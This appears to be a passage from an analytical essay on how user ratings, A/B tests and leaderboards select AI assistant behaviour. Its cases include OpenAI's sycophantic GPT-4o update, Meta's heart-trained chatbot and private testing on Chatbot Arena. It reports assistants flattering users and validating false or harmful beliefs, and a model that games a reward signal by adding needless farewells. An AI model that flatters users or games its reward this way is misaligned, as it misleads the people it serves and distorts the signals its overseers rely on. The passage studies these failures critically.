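At the end of February 2026, people left ChatGPT over a Pentagon contract, which had little to do with its answers. OpenAI had replaced Anthropic on the contract, worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). Anthropic had wanted to keep working with the Pentagon but refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government then ended the relationship. Some critics also mentioned a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Donald Trump (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

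*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. Almost four times as many Americans removed the ChatGPT app on 28 February as on the day before. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by 51% on 28 February, and the app reached first place in Apple's American App Store, up from 124th a month earlier.

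The effect on ChatGPT was much smaller than these figures suggest. Its daily users in the US fell by 13% on the Saturday, but part of that drop may be the usual difference between a Friday and a Saturday. By Sunday they were only 2% below the previous week's level. Worldwide, its daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1% of it had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

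The boycott's contribution to Claude's growth is also uncertain. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports that Claude's American downloads that week were about 20 times their January level, but the analytics company Similarweb warned that other factors may have contributed. The campaign's organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but they counted people who had only shared a message or registered on a website. In Zou's survey almost four months later, ChatGPT was still the main assistant for eight times as many people as Claude.

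The contract didn't improve either assistant's answers, so people who switched because of it were rewarding a company's reputation. They were judging the company by how it dealt with others, much as client fish watch how a cleaner treats another client. Baumard and colleagues' theory depends on people preferring partners who are fair to everyone, and some users apparently did, at least by their own standards. Other users may have approved of the contract. But users can learn very little from a company's dealings with the Pentagon about whether its assistant will tell a user that her business plan is bad.

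### Paying for an assistant without advertising

A company can also compete on trust by giving up income that might tempt it to mislead users, such as payments for sponsored answers. In an experiment within her survey, Zou asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary subscriptions that differed in price, sponsored answers and two privacy features. Removing sponsored answers made people 6.7 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, while each extra dollar a month made them about one point less likely. From this, Zou estimates that avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month to them.

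They put an even higher value, $11.20, on a guarantee that no human would read their conversations, and a lower value, $2.97, on a guarantee that the company would not train on them. No one had to pay these amounts, and price was the most common main reason for a choice. People may also say they would pay to avoid ads and then use a free assistant with ads.

They disliked sponsored answers about as much for sensitive tasks as for ordinary ones. If they had mainly feared biased advice, we might expect them to object more for sensitive tasks. They may have just found advertising annoying, in which case they would be paying for a more pleasant product.

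Rewarding companies that refuse advertising could protect users from bias they can't detect, because users can at least find out whether a company openly sells advertising. Journalists and rivals also have good reason to expose a company that breaks a promise not to sell it. But refusing advertising removes only one motive for bad advice. A company that relies on subscriptions still earns more if its assistant keeps subscribers by telling them what they want to hear.

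## What ratings, A/B tests and leaderboards have selected

Ratings, A/B tests and leaderboards let a company find out what users like without waiting for them to leave. Companies rarely publish the results, but in a few cases we know which version won and what happened next.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose among them. It kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on some of its users. Four employees said that a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely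 to come back to it daily.

The model update described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

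Before a launch, experienced staff also talk to the new model to judge whether it behaves as it should. Some thought this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more worried about its tone and style, and their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to rely on the model's good figures rather than its testers' impressions.

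HH reached all users by Friday 25 April, and they soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users corrected the company within days, more by complaining, which is partner control, than by leaving. But this removed only the most obvious flattery. The restored version, GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

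Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't show how often the chatbot caused the crisis. HH probably explains few of them, because it was the default for only about three days, while the versions that drew less protest were in use for much longer.

It is still unclear why HH did well in the A/B test and badly after its release. People who complain in public may differ from the average user, and praise loses its value once people see that everyone gets it. OpenAI has published no figures showing whether typical users tired of HH. Users in the test may also have liked HH for its other improvements and put up with the flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, where only the sycophancy varied, participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. A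 test that compares whole versions can't separate these possibilities. To do that, OpenAI would have had to compare HH with a copy trained without the thumbs-up signal.

### Training a model to earn hearts

Meta has published a more controlled test of training on users' reactions. Users of its chatbot can add a heart to an answer, and about one answer in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely an answer was to get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. They also trained all three on a safety score and on a helpfulness score that imitated expert raters' judgements.

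Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table shows what changed as the weight on hearts increased.

| | No weight | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

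Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 45 hearts between two groups of this size, so the heavy version's gain of 280 is clear. The moderate version's gain is less certain. The estimate of 45 treats every prompt as independent, but one user may write many prompts and give many hearts.

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the model earned up to 28% more hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but in their own results the heavy version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. That score is only a prediction of what expert raters would say, though it was their best measure of usefulness.

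The heavy version also learned to say goodbye for no reason, and did so repeatedly when one user typed gibberish. People tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to earn one. If that were still true, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points gained. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

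Cheerfulness may be part of what people want from a companion, so some of those hearts may reflect real helpfulness. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes lowered the scores of justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to an assistant that refuses their request.

Different measures of appeal selected for opposite faults. The heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and hearts often come with a farewell. OpenAI's testers found HH, which had won partly on daily return visits, too eager to keep talking.

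Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they seemed to predict loyalty. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a user's first-day answers that earned a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, after controlling for first-day use. But this correlation was measured before anyone trained a model to earn hearts. Users who give hearts to good answers may well come back, but a model that has learned to collect hearts by saying goodbye doesn't give them any more reason to return.

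### Do raters prefer agreement?

Training on ratings produces sycophancy only if the ratings favour it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested whether they do in three collections of human judgements. They used a language model to score each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (explicit agreement) and to assess whether the claim was valid. The model matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time in a check on 299 examples.

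The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. In the first dataset, paid raters chose the more helpful answer to each request as if they had written the request themselves. In the second, visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on answers to their own prompts. The third, Community Alignment, was designed to study differences in values, with participants recruited in five countries.

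| | Paid raters | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On average, raters only slightly preferred agreement, and much of this preference was for agreement with people who were right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters most preferred agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. Of the three groups, Arena's voters are the most like ordinary users, because they bring their own questions. Their votes are consistent with the experiments in which people preferred an assistant that took their side in a quarrel.

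Community Alignment's raters slightly penalised the same kind of agreement, so a company may be able to reduce sycophancy by changing who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge. But the three collections also contain different prompts and answers, so the difference may not come from the raters alone.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these judgements. A small average preference may still matter in training, because Shapira and colleagues proved that strong optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward.

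Replacing users with an AI judge may not prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour it. Another model wrote marking criteria for each value, some of which rewarded answers that validated the user's views. The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model with judges that used these criteria, and other copies with judges that rewarded the opposite of each value. The first set of copies agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the second. For 20 values picked at random, rewarding the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

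Sycophancy can also appear without any selection by users, so a sycophantic answer is not by itself evidence that users selected for it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph user profile just before the user's question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were invented and the questions were designed to provoke agreement, so these figures don't show how often models agree inappropriately in real use.

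### How users rate conversations that may harm them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could disempower a user, which they define as giving her false beliefs, leading her to value judgements that aren't really her own, or getting her to act against her values. In one pattern, people had Claude write their messages to romantic interests, including the emojis, and choose what time to send them. They seemed to send these messages almost unchanged.

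The most common severe cases, conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. Rates were higher for subjects such as relationships.

Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Their share of rated conversations also increased over the period, but the researchers can't tell whether that was because Claude had changed or because different people were leaving ratings.

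Ratings were less favourable when users had noticed the harm. Conversations with signs that a user had adopted a false belief because of Claude were still rated above average, while those with signs that a user had acted against their own values were rated far below average. Many users who had acted against their values had already expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had drafted. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had come to believe a conspiracy theory still believed it, so they had no reason to give Claude a low rating.

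We would expect this if ratings can correct mistakes that users discover but not those they never discover. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people choose whether to rate, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. People who ask an assistant to make their romantic decisions may also be more likely than most to rate it positively.

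Users' preference for disempowering answers did not carry over directly into Anthropic's training signal. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers. They sampled 32 answers to each and chose among them using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the reward model had more answers to choose from. Anthropic's standards seem to have kept users' preference from making the problem worse, but they did not remove the problem.

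### Private trials for a public ranking

A company can test several versions of a model on leaderboard voters before deciding which one to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. A company could see all its scores and publish only the best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and enters its own models on the leaderboard.

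Picking the best score rewards luck as well as quality. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena, the current name of the organisation that runs the ranking, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the copies did not really differ. That is true, but it also means that publishing only the higher score is misleading.

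The two sides disagree about how much a company can gain. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of 50 points or more. Arena objects that they chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 trials and 3,000 votes. If scores have a margin of error of about ±20 points, as in Cohere's trial, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. On the usual scale, a model that leads by *D* points should win a share

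1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of its contests. A lead of 11 points means winning 51.6% of them, and a lead of 20 points means 52.9%. These are small advantages, but they can matter when the top models are close together.

New votes reduce the effect of luck on a model's score, but not the effect of choosing the version that voters like best. When Cohere entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may be luck, but if voters really preferred one version, more votes would confirm it.

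Arena said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is convincing if voters prefer the more helpful answer, but they judge after a single comparison and don't have to live with the advice. In the votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

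Companies can also train their models on data from Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks, which shows that a model can get much better at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask without getting much better in general. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how far the model would have climbed in the real ranking.

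The best-known case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place on Chatbot Arena in early April 2025. This puzzled many users, who didn't find it better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press article from that spring, the ranked version may have been a slightly different model, "optimized for conversationality", that users could not get. If so, people who relied on the ranking were like a client fish that watches one cleaner fish at work and is then served by another.

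Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, companies may still test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and see the results privately. If a company releases one of these versions, the version's score is preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. A company that wants a score published shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it intends to release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models. They still let a company choose the version that voters find most appealing, which Arena doesn't think they should prevent.

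### Why did these choices go wrong?

The accounts of the GPT-4o update give three different explanations. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked, and that users liked flattery too much. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, attributes the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's later account adds that managers overrode a warning, a decision it calls "the wrong call".

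The ignored warning explains why OpenAI released HH, but not why users preferred it. The warning is also easier to recognise in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, notes that odd models are common during development and that testers often struggle to say what is wrong with them. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had misgivings about a version that turned out well, so we can't tell how much weight their unease deserved.

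To tell the other two explanations apart, OpenAI would have had to keep some users on HH and others on an older version for several months. If HH's lead had disappeared, that would have meant the original test was too short. If it had lasted, either HH was better for users or they kept liking something that didn't help them.

Later events suggest that people don't stop liking validation just because time passes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the updates of early 2025 increased usage. In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which validated users less. By October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, was telling staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He declared a "Code Orange", and one goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

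However, GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and competing assistants had improved in the meantime. Most likely, many users would have tired of HH's gushing praise but continued to like milder validation. HH would then have failed longer tests, but GG might well have passed them.

In the other two cases, nobody ignored a warning. Meta's researchers noticed the farewells and reported them. Hearts measured only a small part of what makes an answer good. The leaderboard's problems were the voters' taste and the companies' freedom to choose which of their scores the public saw.

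### When measurement or policy corrected a fault

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and hold back a model whose behaviour worried its testers, even if the A/B results looked good. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

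OpenAI made this change against the wishes of some users, who found the new model cold. By mid-October it had begun to accommodate them by letting customers choose a friendlier personality. A company can resist what its users reward, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage that grows as rivals catch up.

Meta's experiment shows an easier kind of correction. The moderate version kept about a third of the heavy version's gain in hearts, with only a quarter of its loss in helpfulness. The researchers could make that tradeoff because they measured helpfulness separately. On hearts alone, the heavy version would have won. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, which should reduce the reward for unnecessary farewells.

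We can't estimate from these cases how often testing on users goes wrong, because they aren't a representative sample. Millions of people saw HH fail, but a company has little reason to announce that a flattering version lost an A/B test or that users picked the more accurate of two models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and most of them didn't attract that kind of attention. Some failures also go unreported, because people don't complain about flattery they haven't noticed.

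### What longer measurement would and would not fix

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A company could measure this by tracking whether people keep using the assistant, what they later say about its advice, or how things turn out for them.

Retention, the share of users still active after some weeks or months, would reveal faults that irritate people over time. For example, a model that keeps saying goodbye should lose users. But retention also rewards dependence, and it can penalise an assistant that solves a problem in one visit when another would take three. Users were already more likely to return daily to HH than to its rivals.

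In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab stresses that this is a correlation, and lonely people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that measures success by heavy use will count many people who are doing badly among its most satisfied customers.

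Retention is also hard to train on. Someone who leaves after a month may have read hundreds of answers, and the figures don't show which of them mattered. Han and colleagues could predict hearts well from a model's answers, but they warn that retention is much harder to predict. Retention is more useful for comparing finished versions than for teaching a model which answers to give.

Asking users to rate advice again some weeks later would help when they get to see its results. Suppose 80% of users at first approve of an answer that takes their side in a quarrel, and 65% approve of a franker one. The flattering advice turns out badly for 40% of those who approved of it, and the frank advice for 10%. If everyone whose advice turned out badly realises it, approval falls to 48% for the flattering answer and 58.5% for the frank one, so the frank answer now rates higher. If only half of them realise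 it, approval falls to 64% and about 62%, and the flattering answer still rates higher. In this example, the later rating favours the frank answer only if more than about 59% of those with bad advice realise it.

Delayed ratings would therefore catch the messages that Claude's users regretted sending, but not the conspiracy theories they still believed. They would also miss people who had stopped using the assistant, unless the company tracked them down. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about once every ten weeks, and at that pace a rating collected after six months would apply to a version that had already been replaced at least twice.

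Measuring outcomes directly would avoid relying on users' opinions. This is easy for code but much harder for advice on whether to leave a partner. A company can still use an A/B test to measure the average effect of such advice. Ibrahim and colleagues found lower satisfaction with other people after three weeks. An A/B test could detect this effect, though no single user could have traced it to the assistant.

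To measure users' well-being, a company would have to ask about their lives as well as its product, which many would find intrusive. It would also have to decide which outcomes count, since people want different things from their friendships and their work. Most importantly, it would have to be willing to act on the results. In April 2025, OpenAI's figures conflicted with its testers' doubts, and the company followed the figures. A well-being measure would quantify such doubts, but managers would still have to decide whether to give it priority over the number of daily users.
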